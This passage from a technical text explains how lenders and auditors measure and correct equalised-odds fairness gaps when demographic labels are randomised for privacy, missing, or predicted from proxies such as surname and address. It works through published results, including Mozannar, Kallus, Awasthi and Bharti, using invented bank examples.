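*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses randomised response in its fairness tests. About 6% of its American members have volunteered their race or ethnicity. The company randomises these answers, combines them with predictions from names and locations, and compares groups using encrypted data, so that the team with the demographic data and the team with the model's scores never see each other's records. It then deletes the individual data. LinkedIn rejected an earlier design that would have stored the randomised answers, partly because it didn't want to keep a lasting table of deliberately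 false race labels attached to members. The same objection applies to a bank that keeps randomised labels in its training data.

### When equal recorded rates mean equal true rates

Let Z be the randomised label, and let q_yz be the approval rate among people with outcome y and randomised label z. If the predictor ignores Z, each recorded group's rate is a weighted average of the true rates, as with accidental random flips:

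q_yz = Σ_a P(A = a | Z = z, Y = y) · γ_ya

A predictor that ignores the randomised label satisfies equalised odds for the true groups exactly when it does for the recorded ones. Each recorded rate is a weighted average of the true rates, so if the true rates are all equal, the recorded rates are too. For the converse, the weights form a matrix with one row for each recorded group. If every recorded rate is c, then setting every true rate to c solves the equations, because each row adds up to 1. This is the only solution, because the matrix is invertible whenever ε is above zero. The result is Proposition 1 of Mozannar and colleagues, who prove the same for equal approval rates and several other criteria.

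The result applies only to exact equality, because random flips shrink any nonzero gap. At the invented bank, randomising group labels at ε = 1 makes the 20-point gap in true positive rates look like 8.4 points.

The equivalence can also fail completely if the predictor uses the randomised label. The appendix of Mozannar and colleagues contains a predictor that looks fair for the recorded groups and is unfair for the true ones. With the invented bank's 600 repayers and ε = 1, it gives these results on average:

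| | Recorded as men | Recorded as women |
|---|---|---|
| Men who would repay | 292, of whom 173 approved | 108, none approved |
| Women who would repay | 54, none approved | 146, of whom 127 approved |

The bank approves half of each recorded group (173 of 346 and 127 of 254), but its true approval rates are 43% for men and 63% for women. A real classifier could behave like this if another feature, such as a first name, revealed which labels were false.

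### Recovering the true rates

A bank can estimate how many people of each group are in any set of applicants:

estimated true count = (recorded count − π̄ × total) / (π − π̄)

About 253.8 of the 600 repayers carry the label "woman", so the number of women among them is (253.8 − 0.269 × 600)/0.462, or 200. About 173.8 of the 440 repayers whom the bank approved carry that label, and the same formula gives 120 women. Women's true positive rate is therefore 120/200, or 60%. Mozannar and colleagues write this calculation as inverting the matrix of weights, which gives the same result. The classifier must again ignore the randomised label.

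As with accidental flips, correcting for the noise magnifies sampling error. With correct labels, the invented bank's estimate of the gap in true positive rates has a standard error of 4 percentage points. Randomising the labels at ε = 1 raises this to about 9 points. At ε = 0.1 it would be about 82 points, too large for a sample of a thousand applicants to give a useful estimate of the gap.

### Training and correcting with randomised labels

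The adapted procedure again splits the data in half.

1. On the first half, the bank runs the training game of Agarwal and colleagues with the randomised labels in place of the true ones. The learner can choose only predictors that ignore the label.
2. On the second half, the bank recovers the predictor's true error rates by matrix inversion. It then computes a post-hoc correction that allows for the flips.

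New applicants also send randomised labels, so the bank can't control exactly what happens to each true group. With two groups, if it approves people with model output ŷ and label z with probability p_ŷz, members of group a face an average probability of

π·p_ŷa + π̄·p_ŷa′

where a′ is the other group. The linear program uses these averages when it equalises the true error rates. The invented bank shows why this matters:

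| Correction (ε = 1) | Gap in true positive rates | Gap in false positive rates | Mistakes per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.050 | 230 |
| Correct labels throughout | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Probabilities from correct labels, applied to randomised labels | 0.094 | 0.024 | 287 |
| Program that allows for the flips | 0 | 0 | 338 |

In the third row, the correction is too weak because 27% of men are recorded as women and keep their loans. The adapted program compensates by removing 47% of the approvals of people recorded as men, where 25% would be enough with correct labels. Some women also lose their loans, because 27% of women are recorded as men. At ε = 0.1, the best exact correction for this bank is to approve everyone, which makes 400 mistakes per thousand.

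### What the guarantee costs

Theorem 1 of Mozannar and colleagues limits the final gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

gap ≤ (8|A|C² / (min P_ya)²) · √( log(64/δ) / (2n) )

where C is the penalty for privacy:

C = (|A| − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1)

As in the 2017 theorem, the richness of the hypothesis class doesn't affect the bound on the gap. It does affect the bound on the error rate, which also grows with C. If the bank used only the first step, both richness and C would affect the gap, but privacy would not affect the error bound, because counting mistakes requires no group labels.

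For two groups, C is about 1.6 at ε = 1 and 10.5 at ε = 0.1. The bound on the gap is proportional to C²/√n, so the amount of data needed to keep the bound the same grows as C⁴. By this bound, lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 requires roughly 1,900 times as much data.

The actual amount of data needed is probably much lower. The last column of this table uses the standard errors for the invented bank's gap in true positive rates. The last two columns compare the data needed with the amount needed when labels are correct (C = 1).

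| ε | True label sent | C | Data needed by the bound | Data needed at the invented bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 1.05 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 73% | 1.6 | 6 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.5 | 42 times | 18 times |
| 0.1 | 52% | 10.5 | 12,000 times | 420 times |

Based on the standard errors, going from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 requires about 90 times as much data. That is still far more than most lenders have, but the difference matters to an organisation with millions of users.

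The bound is also very loose for small cells. The amount of data it requires grows as 1/(min P_ya)⁴, compared with 1/min P_ya in the 2017 theorem. With ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and a smallest cell of 5%, it would take about 92 billion applicants to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1.

The proof of the error bound appears to have a flaw. It relies on the 2017 lemma that removing a gap of α raises the error rate by at most α, but that lemma assumes the correction can use each person's true group. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of male and female applicants, and half of each group would repay. Its model approves 92% of men and 90% of women who would repay, and 10% of those in each group who would default, so its error rate is 9.5% and its gap is 0.02. The best exact correction has an error rate of 10% with correct labels but 17.5% with labels randomised at ε = 0.1, which exceeds the lemma's maximum of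 11.5%. Almost half of the women are labelled "man", so the bank can hardly reduce men's approvals without reducing women's too. The error bound probably needs another factor of C. The bound on the gap doesn't depend on this step.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on the Adult census records, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute. They compared the full procedure with the first step alone, which was trained on all the training data, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The full procedure had a smaller gap at every privacy level but was less accurate, especially when privacy was strong. The first step alone lost accuracy only when privacy was weak, because with strong privacy the two recorded groups were so similar that the fairness constraint had no effect.

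### When a trusted party holds the true labels

Much less noise can be enough if a trusted party, such as a regulator, collects the true labels and randomises only what it releases. Under this approach, called central differential privacy, changing one person's group label can change the probability of any released result by a factor of at most e^ε (some versions allow a small probability of exceeding this limit).

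Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) explain in *Differentially Private Fair Learning* why encryption alone doesn't keep group labels private. A company and a regulator can use it to train a model together without showing each other their data, but the finished model may still reveal the labels. A support vector machine, for example, consists partly of records from its training data. If race is one of the inputs, anyone who has the model can read the race of the people in those records. Differential privacy prevents this but doesn't stop a company from inferring race from postcodes if the two are closely related in the population.

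The simpler of their two methods is a private version of the Hardt correction. The regulator counts the people with each combination of prediction, group and outcome, adds random noise to each count, and solves the usual linear program with slightly looser limits on the gap. At ε = 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people, regardless of the number of applicants. Under randomised response, the invented bank's estimate of how many women would repay has a standard deviation of about 23 people, which grows with the square root of the number of applicants.

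With 100,000 people, two groups, a smallest cell of 5%, ε = 1 and 95% confidence, privacy adds at most 0.8 percentage points to the gap and 0.24 points to the error rate, compared with ordinary post-hoc correction. At ε = 0.1 it adds at most 8.5 points to the gap, and ten times as much data would bring this back to 0.8. These figures are for the training data and don't include sampling error. For local privacy, with the same 100,000 people and ε = 1, the bound is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

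The private correction still needs each applicant's true group at decision time. The other method of Jagielski and colleagues avoids this requirement by adding randomness to the training game. The auditor adds noise to the gaps it measures, and the learner picks a classifier at random, with better ones more likely. In the ordinary game, a higher cap on the auditor's penalties allows a smaller gap but requires more rounds. In the private game, each extra round releases more information and requires more noise, so a higher cap can reduce accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues found a better trade-off when the classifier may use group membership, though they proved this only for equal false positive rates.

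This learner is also too slow for large models. Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta (2022), in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, developed a method that trains on small batches and adds noise to each update. They proved that it converges to a point where small changes to the model bring almost no improvement, though this may not be the best model. In their experiments, it balanced fairness and accuracy better than earlier private methods at every privacy level.

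Central privacy clearly makes better use of the data, so the case for randomised response depends on whether people trust anyone with their true labels. A data breach or a court order can expose true labels held by a regulator, a risk that randomised response avoids because nobody collects them.

### Choosing the noise to make the data look fairer

Randomised response treats all groups alike. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, looked for the scheme that minimises the difference between the recorded groups' shares of positive outcomes at a given privacy level. In their scheme for two groups, members of the larger group send either label with probability 50%, and members of the smaller group send their true label with probability 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is 82% at ε = 1.

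This is optimal for a different purpose from that of Mozannar and colleagues. Making the recorded groups look alike also hides unequal treatment. At the invented bank, a 20-point gap in true positive rates would appear as 5.9 points, compared with 8.4 under ordinary randomised response. Even with a very high ε, half of the larger group would still have the wrong label.

Randomising group labels can make decisions fairer when a bank trains an ordinary classifier on the randomised data, probably because the model learns to rely less on a label that is often wrong. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that, under certain conditions, a smaller difference between groups in the data leads to a smaller difference in their approval rates. The conditions include that the classifiers being compared are equally accurate and that each approves as many people as have positive outcomes. The theorem doesn't cover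 equalised odds.

In experiments on law school data, the scheme nearly halved the gaps in approval rates and true positive rates at high values of ε, with little loss of accuracy. On COMPAS at ε = 1, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates was still very large, at 20.2 percentage points, compared with 22.3 for a recent post-hoc method at the same accuracy.

They also tried the scheme inside the two-step procedure of Mozannar and colleagues. On the law school data, the scheme gave a smaller equalised-odds gap than randomised response at most privacy levels, with similar accuracy. On the Adult data, its gap was smaller than randomised response's when privacy was weak and larger when privacy was strong. A bank that wants to measure or correct error rates has little reason to prefer the scheme to ordinary randomised response.

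### When some people don't answer

If people can leave the question about their group blank, the bank has correct labels for some applicants and none for the rest. Mozannar and colleagues adapt the training game so that the learner uses everyone's data, while the auditor uses only data from people with labels. A mistake on an unlabelled person still counts as a mistake, but with no fairness adjustment.

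If the people who disclose their group are a random sample, the bound on error depends on the total number of cases, but the bound on the gap depends on the number of labelled cases. With 100,000 past applicants, a 6% response rate and a smallest cell of 5%, the bank can estimate the rate in that cell from only about 300 people. The 94,000 applicants who did not respond help the bank predict repayment but not measure the gap. A richer hypothesis class also makes the bound on the gap larger. The second step of the 2017 procedure would remove this effect, but that step requires group labels at decision time.

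Randomised labels from everyone can be more useful than true labels from a few people. The standard errors above imply that, at the invented bank, a randomised label at ε = 1 is about a fifth as informative as a correct one. Randomised labels from all 100,000 applicants would therefore be about as informative as correct labels from 20,000 chosen at random. People who answer a voluntary question are rarely a random sample, whereas the errors in randomised response are random by design, provided that people follow the scheme.

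Proposition 2 of Mozannar and colleagues confirms that the estimates are correct if, as stated earlier, answering is unrelated to the prediction within each group-outcome cell. Women can answer less often than men, and defaulters less often than repayers, which leaves fewer labels in some cells but doesn't bias their rates. Bias arises when answering depends on something that also affects the prediction, even if nobody considers the bank's decision when choosing whether to answer.

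In a hypothetical example, a bank approves every graduate who would repay a loan, but only a fifth of the non-graduates who would. In each scenario, 60% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates state their sex.

| People who would repay | Number | Approved | Answers, scenario A | Answers, scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, graduates | 100 | 100 | 60 (60 approved) | 60 (60 approved) |
| Women, others | 100 | 20 | 20 (4 approved) | 10 (2 approved) |
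| Men, graduates | 300 | 300 | 180 (180 approved) | 180 (180 approved) |
| Men, others | 100 | 20 | 20 (4 approved) | 30 (6 approved) |

The actual true positive rates are 60% for women and 80% for men. In scenario A, whether people answer depends only on education, and the measured rates are 80% for women and 92% for men, so the gap looks like 12 points instead of 20. The bank can correct this by giving more weight to answers from people who are less likely to answer. Counting each graduate who answers as 1/0.6 people and each non-graduate who answers as 1/0.2 brings the estimates back to 60% and 80%.

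In scenario B, women without degrees answer less often than men without degrees. Both measured rates are then 88.6%, so no gap appears. Weighting by education doesn't help, because both rates become 73.3%. The bank can't discover the problem from its response rates. It sees that 20% of non-graduates answered, as in scenario A, but it doesn't know how many of those who didn't answer are women.

Statisticians call labels "missing completely at random" if who answers is unrelated to anything, "missing at random" if recorded features explain who answers (as in scenario A), and "missing not at random" if who answers also depends on the missing label itself (as in scenario B). *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring in hiring, calls the completely random case nearly impossible when job applicants volunteer their data. It recommends studying why people answer, and suggests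 reporting a range of possible gaps instead of one figure, because no test on the available data can show which kind of missingness is present. LinkedIn tried adjusting for differences between members who did and didn't state their race. Osoba and colleagues report that the adjusted estimates were right about the direction but unreliable about the size, and that the adjustment would have needed recalibrating for every system.

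### Experiments with missing labels

Most experiments on missing labels leave this problem out. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) used American census data to simulate audits that choose among five training and correction methods. The simulations hid between 20% and 100% of the race and sex labels. In some runs, members of the largest group kept their labels four times as often as everyone else. Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with all its labels and a different random seed changed it in 54%. The seed also changed which records the audit used, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

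This suggests that an auditor shouldn't blame missing labels for every change in a recommendation. Missing labels could still be harmful, because Tomar hid them only from the methods that train or correct the model. The audit always used complete labels to measure the gaps and choose between methods, so the bias in the invented case could not occur.

In the FairSplit tests described earlier, Shkabrii and colleagues also removed labels at random. The results are for demographic parity (equal rates of positive predictions), not equalised odds. This table shows how much of the method's reduction in the demographic parity gap remains when labels are missing. With no fairness method, average precision (a measure of how well the classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones) was 84.5%.

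| Labels missing | Share of the reduction that remains | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 81.0% |
| 30% | 72% | 81.4% |
| 50% | 47% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 18% | 84.4% |

The benefit falls roughly in proportion to the number of labels until half are missing, then falls faster. Average precision rises as the fairness method has less effect. The decline in benefit is unlikely to come from having too few labels to estimate the difference between groups, because CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs. Stronger fairness penalties on the labelled photographs might have preserved more of the benefit.

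Randomised response at ε = 1 flips 27% of labels. This is close to the 30% at which FairSplit lost its whole benefit, so the method would have to account for the known flip rate.

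## Measuring and correcting with predicted group labels

With randomised response, an organisation chooses how often group labels are wrong. When a bank guesses labels from surnames and addresses, nobody controls the errors, and they often depend on the same circumstances as the bank's decisions. An audit that uses guessed labels usually combines two datasets. The bank's records contain features, decisions and outcomes, and a second source, such as a census, links features like surname and address to group. Neither dataset contains both a person's group and their outcome.

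### Why many different gaps fit the same data

Suppose a bank has 500 applicants in each of two neighbourhoods, the north and the south. In each, 400 applicants would repay, of whom the bank approved 300 and refused 100, and the other 100 would default. According to the census, the north is 90% white and 10% Black, and the south is the reverse. The bank therefore expects 50 of the northern applicants to be Black, but it doesn't know which ones.

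They could all be among the 300 approved repayers, and the 50 white applicants in the south could all be among the repayers who were refused. Black applicants would then have a true positive rate of 87.5% (350 of 400) and white applicants 62.5% (250 of 400). The opposite arrangement fits the data equally well and reverses the two rates, so the white rate minus the Black rate could be anything from −25 to 25 percentage points.

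Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that this problem is almost unavoidable. If, for some people, the proxies determine neither their group nor their combination of decision and outcome, more than one value of the gap fits the data. A larger sample doesn't help, because neither dataset contains both group and outcome.

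They also worked out exactly which gaps are possible. For each value z of the proxies, the share of approved repayers who belong to group a can be no larger than

min{ 1, P(A = a | z) / P(approved and would repay | z) }

and no smaller than

max{ 0, 1 − (1 − P(A = a | z)) / P(approved and would repay | z) }

The same formulas apply to refused repayers. The highest possible true positive rate for group a combines the largest share of approved repayers with the smallest share of refused ones, and the lowest does the reverse. With two groups, every gap between the resulting limits fits the data and no gap outside them does. The limits depend heavily on how well the proxies predict group:

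| White share, north and south | Possible gap in true positive rates (points) |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | −67 to 67 |
| 90% and 10% | −25 to 25 |
| 99% and 1% | −2.5 to 2.5 |

An analyst can get a single answer by assuming that, among people with the same proxies, group is unrelated to both decision and outcome. Kallus and colleagues consider this unrealistic for surname and address, which can't capture everything that connects race with borrowing. A milder assumption is that, within each outcome and decision, group shares are similar among people with similar proxies. This narrows the range of possible answers, but the analyst can't confirm either assumption from the two datasets.

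In a sample of 14,903 American mortgage applications, they used county, income or both as proxies for race. They compared approval rates because the data did not include defaults. Every range of possible differences between groups was wide and included zero. Sampling error added little, so the uncertainty came almost entirely from the lack of data linking race to decisions. Adding income to county barely narrowed the ranges.

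The second case study, of an algorithm that recommends high or low doses of the blood thinner warfarin, had much better proxies. It covered 4,891 patients. The true positive rate was the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the algorithm recommended one. Two genes predict both race and the right dose. With these as proxies, the data showed a lower true positive rate for Asian patients than for other patients. With current medications as additional proxies, the data also showed a higher rate for Black patients than for other patients. The direction of the difference between white and Black patients remained unclear.

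Even a wide range is useful, because an auditor who reports it avoids giving a single figure with a small margin of error when very different figures fit the data equally well. The auditor can also use the range to decide whether to look for better proxies or a few true labels instead of more applicants.

### Most likely group or weighted average

Auditors often report a single figure. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG, which predicts race from surname and address, in an investigation that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. Later studies tested this kind of audit on mortgage data, where applicants report their own race, and found that using predicted race tended to exaggerate the gap between racial groups.

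Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, explained why. They compared two ways of using predicted probabilities:

- **Thresholding** gives each person a single label if one group's probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5 or 0.8, and drops everyone else.
- **Weighting** counts each person partly in every group. Someone with a 70% chance of being white counts as 0.7 of a white applicant and 0.3 of a Black one.

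The first two rows of this table use their examples, and the third is an additional one. Each neighbourhood has 100 people. The richer one has 70 white and 30 Black residents, and the poorer one has 30 white and 70 Black residents. The original examples concern approval rates, but if everyone in the table would repay, the same figures are also true positive rates.

| Approved in richer area (white, Black) | Approved in poorer area (white, Black) | True gap | Thresholding | Weighting |
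|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70%, 80% | 20%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 80%, 70% | 75%, 65% | 12 | 9 | 4 |

In the first row, thresholding labels everyone in the richer area white and everyone in the poorer area Black, so it measures the gap between neighbourhoods instead of the gap between races. Weighting gives the right answer because neighbours of different races have the same chance of approval.

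When neighbours have different chances, weighting is biased too. It partly averages each person with their neighbours, so it misses some of the difference between them. If the bank favours white applicants within each area, as in the third row, weighting understates the gap. If it favours Black applicants within each area, as in the second, weighting overstates a gap that runs in white applicants' favour. For each group, the error in the estimated approval rate is

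−E[ Cov(membership, approval | proxies) ] / P(membership)

Here Cov(membership, approval | proxies) is the covariance between belonging to the group and getting approval, among people with the same proxies.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications, with race predicted from the census tract alone. Thresholding overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. The error from thresholding also depended on the cut-off, which is largely arbitrary. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63% and tended to make the overstatement worse. The lower cut-off did better only because two biases partly cancelled out, which might not happen in other data.

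An auditor who has to use one of these should probably choose weighting, because its bias has a single source and a predictable direction. But the weighted figure isn't always cautious, because it probably understates the gap if a lender is favouring white applicants over their Black neighbours.

### Weights for equalised odds must use the outcome

The probabilities in the table were correct for people who would repay. BISG's probabilities describe residents in general, and the same is true of most predictors trained only on features and group labels. This matters for equalised odds because the outcome can contain information about a person's group.

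In the next example, the model approves everyone with savings and nobody else. There are 100 women and 100 men in each row.

| | Women who would repay | Men who would repay | P(woman), given savings | P(woman), given savings and repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savers (all approved) | 90 | 60 | 50% | 60% |
| Non-savers (all refused) | 30 | 60 | 50% | 33% |

The true positive rates are 75% for women (90 of 120) and 50% for men (60 of 120), a gap of 25 points. Weighting by P(A | X), the probability of belonging to each group given only the features, counts every repayer as half in each group. Both estimates are then 62.5%, so the estimated gap is zero, even though the probabilities are exactly right and the model's decision depends only on savings.

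Weighting by P(A | X, Y) gives the correct answer. Among the 150 approved repayers, the weights add up to 0.6 × 150, or 90 women. Among the 90 refused repayers, they add up to 30. In general, the estimated true positive rate for group a is

Σ P(A = a | X, Y = 1) · Ŷ / Σ P(A = a | X, Y = 1)

where both sums run over people who would repay. The numerator is the expected number of approved repayers in group a and the denominator is the expected number of repayers in that group, so the ratio approaches the true rate as the sample grows. With P(A | X), this holds only in special cases, such as when group and outcome are unrelated among people with the same features.

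X must include everything the model uses, so that the decision adds no further information about group. If the auditor has only a surname and an address, the weights must also depend on the decision. Kallus and colleagues use these weights, P(A | Ŷ, Y, Z), where Z stands for the proxies, and show that the two separate datasets can't determine them. The auditor therefore needs records of both group and outcome for at least some people.

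### What a small labelled sample adds

Elzayn and colleagues use such a sample to check the direction of the bias. They calculate two estimates from everyone's predicted probabilities. One is the weighted estimate. The other is the slope from a regression of decisions on the predicted probability, which estimates how much the approval rate would change if that probability went from 0 to 1. Let b be the predicted probability of being white, calculated for people with the relevant outcome. Then, among people with that outcome,

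weighted estimate = true gap − E[ Cov(decision, group | b) ] / Var(group)

regression estimate = true gap + E[ Cov(decision, b | group) ] / Var(b)

If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates, with the weighted estimate as the lower limit. If both are negative, the true gap still lies between them, but the weighted estimate is the upper limit. In the third row of the neighbourhood table, the true gap is 12 points, the weighted estimate is 3.6 and the regression estimate is 22.5. In the second row, the covariances have opposite signs, and both estimates are too high, at 18 and 115 points for a true gap of 10. The auditor can use the labelled sample to tell which case applies.

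This requires less information from the labelled sample than estimating the gap directly. If the first covariance is too close to zero for the sample to determine its sign, the weighted estimate is nearly right anyway. But when the proxies are weak, Var(b) is small, and even a small covariance can produce a large error in the regression estimate.

The researchers tested the method on predictions of voter turnout in six southern states where voters report their race, using 150,000 voters per state with true race labels for only 1,500. For approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates, the ranges always contained the true gap to within sampling error. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than those of Kallus and colleagues, which consistently ran from at least −50 to 50 points, and they almost always showed which group was at a disadvantage. On COMPAS, where half of the 1,226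 test records had true labels, the ranges were 1.7 times narrower on average.

The comparison mainly shows the value of the additional labels, because the older method uses no labels linked to outcomes. The labelled voters were also a random sample, whereas people who answer a survey or appear in a matched register may not be. If they are not, the covariances could have different signs in the rest of the population.

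### Accuracy is a poor guide to a group predictor

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, found that predicting group more accurately can fail to improve an audit. They trained seven gender predictors on the Adult census records and used each to estimate the same income classifier's gap in true positive rates between men and women. The true gap was 11.5 points.

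| Gender predictor | Accuracy | Estimated gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.5% | 12.4 |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.3% | 14.5 |
| Support vector machine | 83.8% | 20.5 |
| Neural network | 83.4% | 10.3 |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.7% | 12.0 |

The least accurate of the seven predictors came closest to the true gap. The estimate depends on which people a predictor misclassifies, which is hard to infer from a difference of one or two points in accuracy. More accurate race predictors, such as the neural networks that use names, therefore need a separate test of how well they measure gaps.

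To find out which errors do least harm, Awasthi and colleagues assumed conditional independence, the same condition that protects post-hoc correction from random label flips. The predicted gap is then the true gap multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. If men and women are equally common among repayers, and g_m and g_w are their flip rates, the factor is

|1 − g_m − g_w| / (1 − (g_m − g_w)²)

If the total number of errors is fixed, the numerator is fixed too, and the denominator shrinks as the flip rates move apart. The best predictor with that number of errors makes as many of them as possible in one group.

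If the predictor never mislabels men, everyone it labels a woman is one, so the estimated rate for women is exactly right. Only the estimated rate for men mixes the two groups, because it includes women mislabeled as men. If the predictor mislabels some men and some women, both estimated rates are mixtures.

Awasthi and colleagues proved the result for groups of equal size, and their plots suggest that an uneven split is also best for other sizes. With unequal groups, however, the direction of the errors matters a great deal. This table gives the factor when 100 of 1,000 repayers have the wrong label:

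| Who has the wrong label | 500 men, 500 women | 800 men, 200 women |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of each group | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 100 men | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 100 women | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Leaving out some members of a small group distorts the estimate of its rate much less than including outsiders does. But only 100 women remain in the last case, so the estimate of their rate is less precise.

This result applies only to measurement. A predictor that labels every man correctly but mislabels half of the women would be a poor basis for individual decisions, and many people would object to it for other reasons. The result also depends on conditional independence, under which estimates can only be too small, apart from sampling error. That condition clearly failed for the Adult predictors, since six of the seven estimates were too large.

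### Correcting the estimate

If the condition holds, an auditor can estimate the factor from a small labelled sample and divide by it. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on 2,883 English and German footballers. One model used a player's age and overall rating to predict whether he earned more than the median wage, and another used his name to predict his nationality. A name should give little information about age or rating once nationality and wage are known, so conditional independence is plausible.

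The true gap averaged 14 points, and the uncorrected estimate was off by 8.3 points on average. Correcting it with 250 labelled players reduced the error to 4.6 points, and correcting it with 100 reduced the error to 5.4. An estimate from those 100 players alone was off by 8.4 points. Predicted labels were useful because they let the auditor use a much larger sample.

On the Adult data, the same correction made the estimate worse, even with up to 1,000 labelled people. An auditor should therefore use some of the labelled sample to check the condition before relying on the correction.

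Awasthi and colleagues also derived a formula that doesn't need the condition but does require the predictor's error rates among approved repayers in each group. To estimate these rates, they request the true group labels of people whose predicted probability is closest to one half. On the Adult data, this needed far fewer labels than choosing people at random. The method has no theoretical guarantee, and it may leave confident mistakes uncorrected. For example, BISG can give a Black applicant in a mostly white neighbourhood a high probability of being white, and the method might never select that person for labelling.

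### A guarantee without conditional independence

In *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022) limit the true gap without assuming that label errors are random. The developer needs only the predicted groups and two figures about the predictor's errors. For a bank that predicts sex, U_m is the share of all applicants who are women labelled as men, and U_w is the share who are men labelled as women. Someone who knows applicants' true sex but not their loan outcomes can supply both figures.

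This example shows how much difference a few wrong labels can make. Suppose that 1,000 applicants include 250 repayers with the predicted label "man" and 250 with the predicted label "woman". The bank approves 80% of the repayers labeled "man" and 70% of those labeled "woman", so the gap appears to be 10 percentage points. U_m is 0.03 and U_w is 0.01, so 30 women are labeled "man" and 10 men are labeled "woman".

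The true gap is largest if all 40 mislabelled people would repay, the bank refused the 30 women, and it approved the 10 men. The true positive rates are then

men: (200 + 10) / 230 = 91.3%

women: (175 − 10) / 270 = 61.1%

This is a gap of 30 points. If the bank instead approved the 30 women and refused the 10 men, women would be ahead by 2 points.

Theorem 1 gives these limits in general. Let r_m and r_w be the shares of applicants who would repay and whose predicted label is "man" or "woman" (0.25 each), and let a_m and a_w be their approval rates. If all the mislabelled people would repay, the true shares of male and female repayers are

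N_m = r_m − U_m + U_w = 0.23

N_w = r_w − U_w + U_m = 0.27

The true gap lies between D − U_m·K and D + U_w·K, where D = r_m·a_m/N_m − r_w·a_w/N_w and K = 1/N_m + 1/N_w. In the example, D is 0.221 and K is 8.05, so the gap is between −0.02 and 0.30. The gap in false positive rates has similar limits, calculated from the applicants who would default.

The theorem requires each predicted group's approval rate to lie between U/r and 1 − U/r, where U is the share wrongly given that label. This means that the approved repayers with that label must outnumber the people wrongly given it, and so must the refused repayers. For predicted men, the approval rate must be between 12% and 88%. The bank can check this condition from figures it already has, but it can't check conditional independence that way.

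Bharti and colleagues call the assumption mild, which is true when the predictor is accurate and both groups are large. It fails more easily for small groups, because r is small. It can also fail because the classifier is good, as it would in this example if the true positive rate for predicted men were 90%. Limits on the gap still exist in such cases, but they no longer follow these simple formulas.

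### The best correction may leave predicted groups unequal

The obvious correction is to equalise the two predicted groups' rates. Theorem 2 shows that this gives the best guarantee only if U_m and U_w are equal. Otherwise, the condition for the smallest worst-case gap is

D = (U_m − U_w)·K / 2

Label errors fix the width of the range at (U_m + U_w)·K, which is 32 points here. A correction can only move the range, so the best it can do is to centre it on zero:

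| Approval rates for predicted men and women | Possible true gap (points) | Worst case (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 70% (original) | −2 to 30 | 30 |
| 75% and 75% (equal) | −12 to 20 | 20 |
| 71.3% and 75% (optimal) | −16 to 16 | 16 |

Even with equal rates, the gap could be larger in men's favour than in women's, because up to 30 women could be among the predicted men who were refused, but only 10 men could be among the predicted women who were approved. The optimal correction allows for this by approving predicted men slightly less often.

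Many pairs of rates satisfy the condition, so the bank chooses the most accurate pair with a linear program like that of Hardt and colleagues, using predicted groups in place of true ones. The constraints are now the condition above, for repayers and for defaulters, and the upper and lower limits on approval rates. If the predictor's two kinds of error are equally common, the program becomes the Hardt correction with predicted labels, apart from the limits on approval rates. (The program as printed in the paper has the wrong signs in the first condition. The version here follows Theorem 2.)

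The guarantee weakens quickly as the predictor's error rate rises. With the same four cells of 25% and equally common errors in both directions, the tightest possible guarantee limits the gap to about four times the predictor's overall error rate. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points therefore requires an error rate of 1.25% or lower. At 17%, roughly BISG's error rate in the large voter study described earlier, the guarantee would limit the gap only to 68 points.

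Part of the weakness comes from assuming that every mislabelled person has the outcome that makes the gap largest. The limits for true positive rates are calculated as if all the errors were among repayers, and those for false positive rates as if the same errors were all among defaulters. If the bank in the example knew that half of each kind of error occurred among repayers, the smallest worst-case gap in true positive rates it could achieve would fall from 16 points to 8. A small sample of people whose group and outcome are both known would provide this information.

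### The chest X-ray experiment

Bharti and colleagues tested the method on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. One neural network predicted whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and another predicted the patient's sex from the image. The sex predictor was wrong 2.3% of the time, and one kind of error was about twice as common as the other.

Before correction, the data guaranteed only that the gap in true positive rates was at most about 0.10. The optimal correction reduced this limit to 0.06, with a small loss of accuracy. Equalising the predicted groups' rates gave a weaker guarantee. In a simulation where all the predictor's errors went in one direction, equalising the rates gave a worse guarantee for false positive rates than making no correction.

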